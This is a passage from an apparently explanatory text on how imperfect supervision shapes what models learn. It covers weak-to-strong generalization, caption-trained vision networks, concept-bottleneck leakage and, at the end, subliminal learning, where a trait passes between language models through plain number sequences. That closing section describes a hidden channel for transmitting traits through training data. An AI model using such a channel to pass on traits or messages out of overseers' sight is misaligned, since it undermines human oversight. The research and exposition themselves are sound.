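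This doesn't show that the network used those features to diagnose disease, but training could have encouraged it to. Suppose doctors had often missed a certain disease in Black patients, so the records listed too many of them as healthy. Race would then help predict the records, and training would reward the network for using it. Banerjee and colleagues warn that radiologists could not tell from the X-rays that this was happening, because they cannot see the features the network is responding to.

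A hospital that had recorded its patients' race could still compare how often the network misses the disease in Black and white patients. But it would need a more accurate test for the disease than the original diagnoses, since a network that had learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes would match those diagnoses.

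## Labels that are partly wrong

A network trained on doctors' diagnoses need not repeat all of the doctors' mistakes. The number of mistakes matters less than whether they follow a pattern the network can learn, such as missing a disease more often in Black patients.

### Random slips and regular mistakes

Suppose that only 80% of the codes on the tokens' tags are now correct. In one version of the example, a faulty printer has swapped the codes on a random fifth of the tags. The learner can see which tokens have the same shade, so it can go by the majority of the labels for each shade. After five tokens of one shade, the majority is wrong only if at least three of the five labels are wrong, and the chance of that is

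10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or 5.8%. After 25 tokens it is about 0.04%. The teacher, who still goes by the tags, is wrong about one token in five, so the learner ends up far more accurate than its teacher. This doesn't breach the data processing inequality, because the learner also sees the tokens.

In the other version, someone printed the tags in poor light and took every dark red token for a green one. Dark red tokens make up 20% of the heap, so the tags are again 80% correct. But the most common tag on dark red tokens is now wrong, however many of them the learner sees. A learner that can tell dark red from bright red can reproduce the tags exactly, and its accuracy then stays at 80%.

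A learner that saw hue but not brightness would do better. Half of the tokens are red, and 60% of those are labelled "A", so a learner that goes by the majority label would call every red token "A" and sort the whole heap correctly. It can't copy the teacher's mistake because it can't see what the mislabelled tokens have in common.

The sharper-eyed learner might first guess that "A" means red and treat the first few exceptions as random mistakes. But if the mistakes were random, the chance that the first five would all be dark red tokens is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The learner would soon have to decide whether the concept excludes dark red or the teacher is wrong about dark red tokens, and the labels don't show which is true.

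### A weak model teaches a stronger one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, brought this problem into the laboratory. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small model supervise a large one:

1. They trained the small model on a task with correct labels, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
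2. They trained the large model on the small model's labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels.

A large model that only imitated its teacher would be no more accurate than the teacher. Burns and colleagues called any improvement on the teacher weak-to-strong generalization, and measured it by the "performance gap recovered":

(learner's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

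In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that named 56.6% of pictures correctly. A newer network reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, or 41.5%. Another network closed a larger share of its gap, 57.8%, but was less accurate, at 60.7%, because it reached only 63.7% even with correct labels.

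Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The results varied a good deal by task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of questions about language, science, ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak teachers; often more than 50% for the largest learners |
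| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when teacher and learner were close in size |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The last task matters most in practice, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots, and it had the worst results.

Burns and colleagues found that learners often did better if the training also rewarded them for trusting their own judgement. In place of the teacher's label, the learner's target became a mixture:

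(1 − α) × teacher's label + α × learner's own verdict

Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, while the learner predicts that it is correct, which counts as 1. With α at 0.75, the highest value used, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. This is closer to the learner's prediction than to the teacher's, so training favors the learner's. With the smallest teacher and the largest learner, this method raised the typical share recovered on the 22 sets of questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. It also relied on knowing that about half of the answers in each set were correct, which a real describer may not know.

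### Mistakes that are easy to copy

A trained model gives much the same answer each time it is asked the same question, so asking it 25 times would not average out its mistakes. Those mistakes can still be effectively random for a learner that has no simple way to predict them. Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters by comparing equally accurate teachers that made different kinds.

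The experiment used the list of numbers by which a language model represented science questions. The teacher could use only some of these numbers and the learner could use all of them, so the learner could reproduce anything the teacher did. When trained on the teacher's labels, the learner was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the teacher's mistakes were replaced with the same number of random ones, the learner became much more accurate than its labels. These results show the same contrast as the two heaps of tokens, but with real data.

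A further experiment added the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The learner could then match its training labels just by copying the verdict. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Rewarding the learner for trusting its own judgement had previously brought the share to about 80%, but now brought it only to 4.6%.

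### The part of an error that lasts

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out which of a teacher's errors a learner inherits. In their simplest example, the labels are numbers, and each input has a true value y with mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model's representation contains y, while the weak model's contains a mixture of y and unrelated noise z, which also has variance 1. A proportion η of the mixture's variance comes from y.

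If η is 0.8, the best the weak model can do is to give the label

0.8y + 0.4z

The teacher's label, 0.8y + 0.4z, understates y because guessing nearer the average reduces the expected error when a measurement is noisy. The label's error is 0.2y − 0.4z, and the average square of this is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The learner is trained to predict these labels, but it can't predict z, which is unrelated to y, so its best prediction is 0.8y. That leaves an error of 0.2y, with an average square of 0.04. In general, if the teacher's average squared error is 1 − η, the learner's is (1 − η)². Xue and colleagues give an example in which 0.4 becomes 0.16.

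These are squared errors, not proportions of wrong labels. If only the sign of y mattered, this teacher would be right about 85% of the time and the learner would always be right, because 0.8y has the same sign as y.

The error that remains, 0.2y, is one the strong model could have avoided if it had received correct labels. Xue and colleagues prove a general version of this. Write y now for the list of correct labels for n examples. The gap between what the strong model learns from the teacher and what it would have learned from correct labels is approximately

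‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

P_w keeps the part of the correct labels that the weak model's representation can express, so I − P_w leaves the rest. P_s then keeps whatever part of the rest the strong model can express. The lasting loss therefore comes from what the strong model can represent and the weak one can't. The strong model can represent the difference between dark and bright red, so it learns the teacher's mistake about dark red as if it were correct.

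The proof assumes that both representations stay fixed during training and that each model learns only a linear function of its representation. It also assumes squared error, many examples, and that any part of the representations that doesn't reflect general patterns behaves like unstructured noise. Real training often breaks the first two assumptions. Even so, Xue and colleagues computed a version of this quantity without using any labels, and it correlated strongly with the learner's error in tests on 150 small networks for predicting molecular properties and 52 language models. In some of these tests, training changed the whole model.

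Under their theory, a learner can also match nearly all of the teacher's labels in training and still be more accurate than the teacher on new examples. It can memorise the teacher's mistakes through details peculiar to each example, as someone might remember a wrongly tagged token by its scratches. A new token has different scratches, so the memorised mistake does not carry over to it.

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is random and never trained, with a wider network as the learner. Under certain assumptions about the target, the learner's error again shrinks as the square of the teacher's error, which matches the limit earlier researchers had proved. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a learner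 copies the teacher's errors in the patterns it learns and mostly suppresses them elsewhere, but that the teacher's blind spots limit how well the learner can perform.

### Disagreement, neighbours and new features

Before this, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had related a learner's improvement to how far it ends up disagreeing with its teacher's labels, which they call the misfit. Their theorem is

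learner's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

With the numbers above, the learner predicts 0.8y and the labels are 0.8y + 0.4z, so the misfit is the average square of 0.4z, or 0.16. Subtracting this from the labels' error of 0.20 gives 0.04, exactly the learner's error. A learner that reproduces its labels perfectly has a misfit of zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that it improves on them.

The theorem uses squared error and requires that averaging any two functions available to the learner gives another available function, as is true of linear functions. It also assumes that the learner can represent the truth. A learner that perceived only the size of the tokens would also disagree with many of the labels, but because it lacked the information needed to judge them. Charikar and colleagues prove a looser version for learners that can come close to the truth, so their result is most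 useful when there is independent reason to think the learner can do the task.

The misfit measures the improvement but doesn't explain why a learner would disagree with its teacher in the right places. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain this by the structure of the data. If most mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, and the learner tends to treat neighbours alike, it cannot fit the mistakes without getting the neighbours wrong. The random misprints meet this condition, since each wrong tag is surrounded by correct ones on tokens of the same shade. The dark red tokens mostly don't, because their nearest neighbours are other dark red tokens with the same wrong label. Xue and colleagues object that this account covers only learners that fail to fit the mistakes, not those that memorise them harmlessly.

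*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) describes how a learner could come to use a feature that its teacher cannot. Its example is recognising dogs in pictures, where the face is an easy sign and the tail a hard one. In the paper's mathematical model, the hard sign comes in two opposite versions. A linear teacher that treats one version as evidence for a dog has to treat the other as evidence against, so it can only guess when there is no face. The learner, a nonlinear network, can respond to both versions.

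Suppose that, of 100 pictures, 40 show only a face, 40 show a face and a tail, and 20 show only a tail. The teacher labels the 80 pictures with faces correctly and guesses on the other 20, getting about half right, so about 90 labels are correct. Sixty pictures show a tail, and about 50 of these are labelled correctly, 40 of them because they also show a face. That is enough for the learner to work out what a tail indicates and then sort the pictures that show only a tail. Similarly, the radio network learned from a camera's labels of people in plain view and could then find people behind a wall.

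This works only if enough examples show both signs. When Oh and colleagues used plenty of examples, the learner sorted new pictures almost perfectly early in training, while it still disagreed with some of the teacher's labels. When they kept training it until it matched every label, its error rose again to about the teacher's level. With fewer examples, the learner memorised irrelevant details of each picture, and whether that did harm depended on the exact number of examples.

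### How many labels to take from one teacher

More labels reliably help when the mistakes are random. When a model supplies the labels, adding more can eventually hurt, even if the learner always finishes training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows this for a learner with no advantage over its teacher. Both are linear models with p weights, trained in the same way until they fit their data exactly. The teacher learns from noisy labels, and the learner from m new examples that the teacher has labelled.

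When the learner has fewer examples (m) than weights (p), many sets of weights fit its labels, and it takes the set with the smallest norm. In effect, the examples determine m combinations of its weights, and the other combinations stay at zero. If the teacher's values for those other combinations were mostly noise, the learner does better without them. But if m is too small, the learner also loses too much of what the teacher got right. Once m reaches p, the learner copies the teacher exactly.

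The best values of m depend on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary. In the main case, the variance of the k-th most variable direction falls as 1/k^α. If α is 2 or less, the learner can beat its teacher throughout the range below p. If α is larger, it can do so only in part of that range. The useful range can also split in two, with harmful values in between.

In the second part of their paper, Zeinalpour and Najafi give the learner more features than the teacher. If the number of labels is the main limit on how closely the learner can copy the teacher, adding labels eventually removes the learner's advantage. If the number of features is the tighter limit, more labels help. They cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which language models also lost their advantage after too many teacher-labelled examples, so the effect is probably not limited to linear models. But the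 thresholds come from formulas for simple models, so we shouldn't expect them to give the right number of labels for a chatbot.

### Which labels to trust

Another approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to score a weak model's answers from the numbers in the model's last layer. They trained the network on exam questions with known answers, then used it to score the weak model's answers to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. They then trained a stronger model on only the highest-scoring answers. The table shows average accuracy for the largest learner in each of two language model families, OLMo2 and Qwen3. The teachers, the smallest models in the same families, scored 43.1% and 52.6%.

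| What the learner trained on | OLMo2, 13 billion weights | Qwen3, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| A random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labels the teacher was most confident about | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Labels the small network trusted most | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| The same number of correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Across eight pairs of teacher and learner, the trusted labels were statistically as good as correct ones in five and better in one. The method did especially well with OLMo2, where the teacher's own confidence was little help. With Qwen3, random labels already produced most of the improvement. The same happened in a mathematics test, where a Qwen3 teacher solved only 4.3% of the test problems. Its learner's score rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with randomly chosen answers, 26.6% with trusted ones and 27.4% with correct ones.

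The filter needs correct labels from a related set of questions, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that it worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Researchers also can't read a human describer's internal state this way. They can ask people how sure they are, but the results for the teacher's confidence suggest that their answers may not identify the mistakes.

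Even perfect filtering can leave a concept ambiguous. If the learner never hears a label for a dark red token, the remaining labels fit both "red" and "bright red". In a comparable chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions, but only to puzzles that people find easy. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

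Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that choosing the most accurate of several describers can be a mistake. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the learner's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures could arise if the supervisors' error consisted of two parts, 4 and 1, and the learner would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the learner can represent only the smaller part, its total error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its total error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than the supervisors' error.

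The result is similar for the tokens. If a describer is right 95% of the time but always mislabels one shade, a learner that copies its labels will stay at 95%. The learner eventually does better with a describer who is right only 70% of the time but makes random mistakes, because after 25 labels for each shade, the majority label would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

Li and Cai also prove that a learner may be unable to tell which supervisor to learn from, no matter how many unlabelled examples it has. They describe two possible truths that would look identical to the learner. Under one, learning from the first supervisor gives a squared error 1 higher than that supervisor's own, and under the other, 3 lower. Comparing the supervisors doesn't settle the matter, because it cannot reveal a mistake they all share. For example, five people who judge the tokens in the same poor light will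 make the same mistake about the dark red ones. A small number of correct labels can settle it. These results assume squared error and a linear learner, but the point about shared mistakes holds more widely.

### Selecting a concept or creating one

Burns and colleagues hoped the small model's labels would bring out what the large model had learned from its earlier training on text, and did not expect them to teach it anything new. For the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as further training, which is hard to explain unless those models had already learned most of what the task required.

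In the OLMo2 results, the learner (the larger model) answered 73.8% of the questions correctly before it saw any of the teacher's labels. On the measure that Burns and colleagues used, it would already have recovered 81% of the gap between the teacher and a version of the learner trained on correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid counting this prior knowledge as improvement by measuring from the learner's own starting point.

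Selecting a concept from a known set takes far less information than building one from scratch. A yes-or-no label with a 20% chance of being randomly wrong carries about 0.28 bits when both answers are equally common. A learner choosing among 1,024 equally likely concepts needs 10 bits, so about 36 such labels could in principle be enough. A learner that has to sort 1,024 kinds of object into two groups, with no idea which groupings are likely, needs 1,024 bits, one for each kind, and therefore thousands of these labels.

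The experiment with AlexNet is a partial exception, since its learners had never seen a category label before. But they had already learned to represent pictures by training on a large unlabelled collection, so the labels only had to pick out directions in that representation. The describer supplied the category boundaries, but most of the learners' ability to detect the differences between categories came from the unlabelled pictures.

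Labels can also change a model's representation, even when many of them are wrong. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a linear function that predicted the answer from a model's last layer. It was 72% accurate on average. After they trained the model on a weak teacher's labels, a linear function fitted the same way was 78% accurate, compared with 82% for a model trained on correct labels. The weak teacher's labels had made the correct answer easier to extract, but they had not created a concept from nothing, because the information was in the model's input and, to a large extent, already in its last layer.

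A person who can't perceive a distinction might still get a learner to select it with a few dozen rough labels, provided the learner has the target concept and no rival that fits the labels better. But labels that are wrong about dark red fit "bright red" perfectly and "red" only 80% of the time, so a learner that has both concepts may well select "bright red". This depends on how strongly the learner favours "red" to begin with, which the describer may be unable to find out.

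Burns and colleagues give two more reasons why supervising a very capable model could be harder than their experiments suggest. First, the tasks they used probably resemble questions that people had already answered somewhere in the training text, whereas a very capable model may work out answers that nobody has written down. Second, their large models had no special training in predicting the mistakes of small ones, and the larger the learner, the fewer of its teacher's mistakes it copied. Training on human writing, by contrast, gives a model a lot of practice at predicting people. A model trained on thousands of medical records may be able to predict very well which patients doctors tend to misdiagnose.

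## How captions and explanations shape a network's representations

Since about 2021, many vision networks have learned from image captions instead of fixed lists of labels. These captions include photographers' titles and the short descriptions that websites attach to images for people who cannot see them. Captions like these cover only what their writers thought worth mentioning.

### Matching pictures to captions

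Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known method, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. At first they trained a network to predict each caption word by word, but it learned slowly because people write such different things about similar pictures. Training the network to match each picture in a batch to its caption was about twelve times as efficient.

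CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of N pictures with their captions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768.
2. Compute the similarity s(i, j) of every picture i to every caption j. It is highest when the two lists point in the same direction.
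3. For each picture, turn the similarities into probabilities, so that caption j gets e^(s(i,j)/τ) divided by the sum of e^(s(i,k)/τ) over all captions k. The number τ controls how much a small difference in similarity matters.
4. Do the same for each caption across all the pictures.
5. Change the weights of both networks slightly to lower the loss.

The loss is

−(1/2N) Σᵢ [ln P(caption i | picture i) + ln P(picture i | caption i)]

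The training error of CLIP, a network that learns from captioned pictures, falls when its representation of a picture becomes more similar to that of the picture's own caption or less similar to those of other captions. Engineers call this contrastive training. After training, CLIP can sort new pictures by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it matched an established network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that network had learned from.

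### Two dogs with one caption

Suppose a batch contains two photographs, one of a dog facing left and one of a dog facing right, both captioned "a dog on the grass". Because the captions are identical, each picture is equally similar to both. The probability of the correct caption is therefore 1/2, however clearly the network distinguishes the dogs. Adding other captions to the batch can only lower that probability.

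Going from captions to pictures, the network can prefer one dog, but it then has to prefer the same dog for both captions. If the left-facing dog gets probability p and the other gets 1 − p, the average loss for the two captions is

−½ [ln p + ln(1 − p)]

The loss on these two pairs is 1.20 when p is 0.9 and reaches its minimum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when p is 0.5. At that minimum the network scores both dogs as fitting the caption equally well, so it isn't rewarded for separating them. If one caption had been "a dog looking left", the loss could have approached zero, but only for a network that could tell left from right.

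The network can still represent the difference, however, because the two pictures' lists of numbers can differ without changing their similarity to any caption. A network that responds to direction because of earlier training may therefore continue to do so. It may also learn about direction if direction tends to occur with something that people mention.

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved that contrastive training can recover the factors that pictures and text share. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, extended the theory to captions that omit some factors and get others wrong. Under their assumptions, the best possible representation depends only on the factors that captions report reliably. The proof uses a simplified loss, so they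 also tested a practical one. In a simulation with ten independent factors, they could predict the reported factors almost perfectly from the network's representation, and the omitted ones hardly at all. When the factors were correlated, they could partly predict some of the omitted ones too.

In that simulation, the representation had only as many numbers as there were reliably reported factors, so it had no room for anything else. Real networks have hundreds more numbers than they need for such factors. The simulation is therefore better evidence about what captions teach than about what a large network will lose.

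Omissions can be useful. Cai and colleagues found that leaving factors out of captions made some classifications more accurate when the distribution of those factors later changed. For example, someone who wants a network to recognise cows on a beach might prefer captions that never mention grass.

### Titles that don't describe the picture

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, tested how much the quality of captions matters. They compared CLIP with SimCLR, which matches pictures to altered copies of themselves instead of to captions. They trained both on the same pictures, then measured how well a simple classifier could use each network's representations for other recognition tasks. These are the results for 100,000 pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing website:

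| What the network matched each picture to | Average accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|
| An altered copy of the picture | 55.5% |
| The title its owner gave it | 34.7% |
| One caption written by a captioning model | 54.8% |
| One of five such captions, chosen afresh each time | 58.8% |

The pictures were the same throughout, so the owners' titles must account for the low score. People seldom title a photograph with what anyone can see in it. With 500,000 Flickr pictures, training with the titles scored 58.8%, compared with 55.4% for training without text, so a large enough collection can partly make up for poor captions.

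But size helps only if some captions mention the distinction. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of two billion pictures, describe where one thing is in relation to another. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black". People also rarely mention exact numbers, what a picture does not contain, or what happened before or after it, because viewers usually don't need to be told these things.

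CLIP models trained on such captions scored between 26% and 31% on questions about position and about 12% on questions about negation, where guessing would give 25% on both. Each negation question offered four captions of the form "a photo of a dog that is not brown", only one of which named a quality the object lacked. A model that ignored the word "not" would tend to match the image to one of the other three. More data and larger models improved counting but did little or nothing for the rest.

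The captions' writers could see where things were and had the words for it, so their shortfall is easier to remedy than the ones earlier describers had. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 pictures, following either the instructions used for COCO, an older collection, or new ones that requested the missing information:

| Captions that included | COCO's instructions | New instructions |
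|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 14% |
| Number | 23% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 52% |
| Before or after | 2% | 44% |

Some other instructions covered only numbers and positions, and they produced hardly any captions about time. So whoever writes the instructions has to know what is missing.

Some of the commercial models tested, all from 2024, had largely overcome the problem with position. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on position, though only 64.7% on negation. The companies haven't published their training data, so it is unclear whether better captions caused the improvement.

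### Pictures that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for the effects of such gaps in CLIP's representations. The researchers searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP represented as nearly identical but DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without text, represented as quite different. For each pair, they then wrote a question about how the two pictures differed, such as whether the dog was facing left or right.

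People answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly. The models had to get both questions about a pair right to score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Most models did worse than that, and only GPT-4V and Gemini did better. The researchers sorted the confusions into nine types, including direction, number and viewpoint. Larger CLIP models with more training data improved on only two types, colour and the state an object is in. People often mention colour, at least, in captions.

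The researchers chose these pairs because CLIP confused them, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens. High similarity also doesn't prove that the difference had disappeared, because a later network might be able to use whatever small difference remained. But models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same types of question as CLIP, so in practice they recovered little of what CLIP had blurred.

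### Vision without captions

If captions leave so much out, a network trained on pictures alone might do better. Earlier comparisons had mostly favoured CLIP for answering questions about pictures, but CLIP had trained on far more pictures than its rivals. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and picture-only networks on the same two billion pictures, then froze each network and trained a language model to answer questions from its output.

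CLIP improved little beyond 3 billion weights, while the networks trained without text kept getting better. At 5 billion weights and above, they averaged higher than CLIP across sixteen tests. They even came close to CLIP at reading charts and printed text, which are also visual patterns. The result supports the view in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) that visual representations do not need language supervision. Language still had some influence, because the makers of the collection had used captions to select the pictures.

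Other recent results fit the idea that a network learns to see from pictures and learns names from language. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compares SigLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on captioned still pictures, with a network trained on video without text, after attaching each to a language model. The video network scored 59.7% on questions about the direction of movement, against SigLIP's 39.9%, while the two were almost level on general knowledge. SigLIP's lack of training on moving pictures may matter as much as its training on captions. On questions about speed, the two were about equal until the researchers added another form of supervision, which raised the video network's score by 32.8 points and SigLIP's by 11.4. The video network had apparently learned something about speed that ordinary captions and questions did not bring out.

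*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could apply names for broad categories to pictures when their training on pictures had never included those names. Training the vision network with captions made no significant difference. The language model evidently supplied most of what was needed, as text-only models do when they answer questions about colour.

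*CAPTOR* (2026) describes a method for naming what a frozen vision network already distinguishes. It groups image patches according to the network's representations, then counts which words tend to appear in the captions of images that contain each group. Objects get names easily, but surfaces and materials mostly do not, because people rarely mention them. The method also cannot give different names to patches that fall into the same group. Better captions would fix the first problem but not the second, which comes from the network's own representations.

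Leaving a detail out of a caption can instead make a network learn it, if the network has to produce the picture. In *CLASP* (2026), an image generator learns what a particular red backpack looks like by adjusting a small set of added weights, called an adapter. If every training caption includes the word "red", the word already accounts for the colour, so the adapter doesn't need to store it. A later request for "a photo of backpack" then produces a grey backpack. If "red" is removed from the captions, the adapter has to learn the colour, because the generator still has to reproduce it.

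### Predicting a description

A description can also be an extra thing for a network to predict while it learns another task. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-shot Classification*, used this to help networks learn new concepts from very few pictures. Their method averages the representations of a concept's examples to form a prototype, then sorts new pictures by how similar they are to it. During training, a second network has to reconstruct a description of the concept from the prototype. The loss is

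classification loss + λ × description loss

where the description loss is −ln of the probability that the second network gives to the actual description, and λ sets how much this counts.

Suppose two possible representations sort the training pictures equally well, but only one preserves colour, and the description includes the word "red". The second network gives "red" a probability of 0.9 when it uses the representation with colour, for a loss of about 0.11. When it uses the other, it can do no better than give each of four colours a probability of 0.25, for a loss of about 1.39. With λ at 5, the total loss differs by about 6.4, so training strongly favours the representation that keeps colour, whereas training on the labels alone would favour neither.

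At test time, the researchers discarded the second network and provided no descriptions. In one test, the network saw four examples of each concept, which was a spatial relation between two coloured shapes. Descriptions during training raised accuracy from 60.6% to 67.3%, where guessing would give 50%. In the other test, the network chose among five species of bird after seeing one photograph of each, and descriptions during training raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.2%. The descriptions did not cover the species in the test, so they must have helped by making the representations more useful in general.

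Mu and colleagues also tried an earlier method in which the network generates a description and uses it to sort the pictures. With the birds, this scored only 54.0%, less than using no language. The generated descriptions were sometimes wrong, and the method could not use the network's representations of the pictures instead. When the researchers paired descriptions with the wrong concepts, the network for shapes did worse. The network for birds needed correct descriptions to benefit from language, but with wrong ones it did no worse than without language.

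More recent results suggest that language helps most when a network could predict the labels from more than one feature of the image. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that one form of guidance raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1% on a test of face photographs designed to expose reliance on misleading shortcuts. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures that networks already classify well.

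### Explanations that settle which feature matters

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, studied a harder task. A simulated agent learning by trial and error had to find the odd one out among four objects. For example, one object might be the only green one, while the other features came in pairs, such as two large objects and two small ones. The agent therefore had to compare all four objects to know which feature mattered.

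Some agents also learned to predict explanations, such as that a choice was wrong because other objects were the same colour. These agents chose correctly more than 90% of the time. In a three-dimensional room, where the agent could not see everything at once, agents without explanations stayed close to chance. Training them to reconstruct the whole scene did not make up for the missing explanations. A scene contains more information than an explanation, but an explanation contains only what the agent needs for the task.

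In a second experiment, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture. Agents could earn the reward by using any of the three, just as "red" and "from the first workshop" both fit the teacher's tokens, but the explanations mentioned only one. The researchers then tested the agents on scenes where a different object was the odd one out for each feature. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, which was easiest to learn. Those trained on explanations about shape or texture chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had been the same.

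This is surprising because nobody had told the agents to act on the explanations. A likely reason is that they learned to predict the explanations much faster than they learned the task. By the time they were learning what to choose, they already had a good representation of, say, unique shapes to draw on.

In a third experiment, agents could change an object's features with a "magic wand" to find out which feature earned the reward, before a final choice worth ten times as much. Only the agents given explanations learned to experiment this way. The explanations named the feature that mattered, but that feature changed between episodes, so the agents could not memorise it.

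In all of these experiments, a program with complete information about every object wrote the explanations. A describer like the token teacher, which has to borrow the words for a feature, might borrow the wrong ones. Its explanation could then steer the learner to the wrong feature just as effectively.

### Units named after concepts

Engineers sometimes require a network to base its decisions on concepts that people have named. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict concepts from a picture and then use only those predictions to produce an answer. One graded arthritis and another identified birds. If the network wrongly predicts that a bird has red wings, a person can correct that prediction and the network will revise its answer.

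However, the unit may carry more than its name suggests. Suppose there are four equally common species. Species 1 and 2 have red wings, 3 and 4 do not, and "red wings" is the only named concept. The unit gives a number between 0 and 1:

| Species | Red wings? | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 |
| 3 | no | 0.10 |
| 4 | no | 0.01 |

Anyone who reads a value above 0.5 as "yes" will find the unit correct every time. But the rest of the network can use the exact value to tell all four species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

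I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concept and ĉ the unit's exact value. Knowing that a bird has red wings leaves two species, or 1 bit of uncertainty, and the exact value removes it. The leakage is therefore 1 bit.

Training encourages this when the network learns concepts and answers together. The values in the table raise the concept loss by only about 0.06 on average, while distinguishing the two remaining species can lower the answer loss by up to 0.69. Nobody has named the difference between species 1 and 2, but the network has learned it from the species labels and stored it in a unit that people named after something else.

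Leakage can make a truthful correction harmful. For example, an expert might look at a bird of species 2, agree that its wings are red, and set the red-wings unit to exactly 1. If the rest of the network has learned to associate values close to 1 with species 1, it will then give the wrong answer.

One remedy is to round the values to 0 or 1. Another, which *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes, is to train the second stage separately on the true concepts, so that it never learns to use the small differences. In the example, either remedy would limit the network to guessing between two species. Rounding is less effective when there are many units, because together they can form many patterns. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no units could capture a surprising amount of information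 about pictures of handwritten digits.

A unit can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced units back to the parts of the input that affected them and found that these parts did not correspond to anything meaningful. Checking whether a unit's answers match the named concept would not reveal this if the concept and the actual cause always occurred together.

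### A fondness for cats in a list of numbers

Information that people cannot see can also pass from one model to another. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the researchers tell a language model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a second model on these sequences, which never mention cats. The second model then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal or begins an answer with "Purrfect!"

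Cloud and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% after training on numbers generated by a copy of itself that favoured owls. They did not find the effect when the model generating the numbers and the model trained on them came from different starting models. This is evidence against the idea that the numbers contain a code for "owl" that any capable model could learn.

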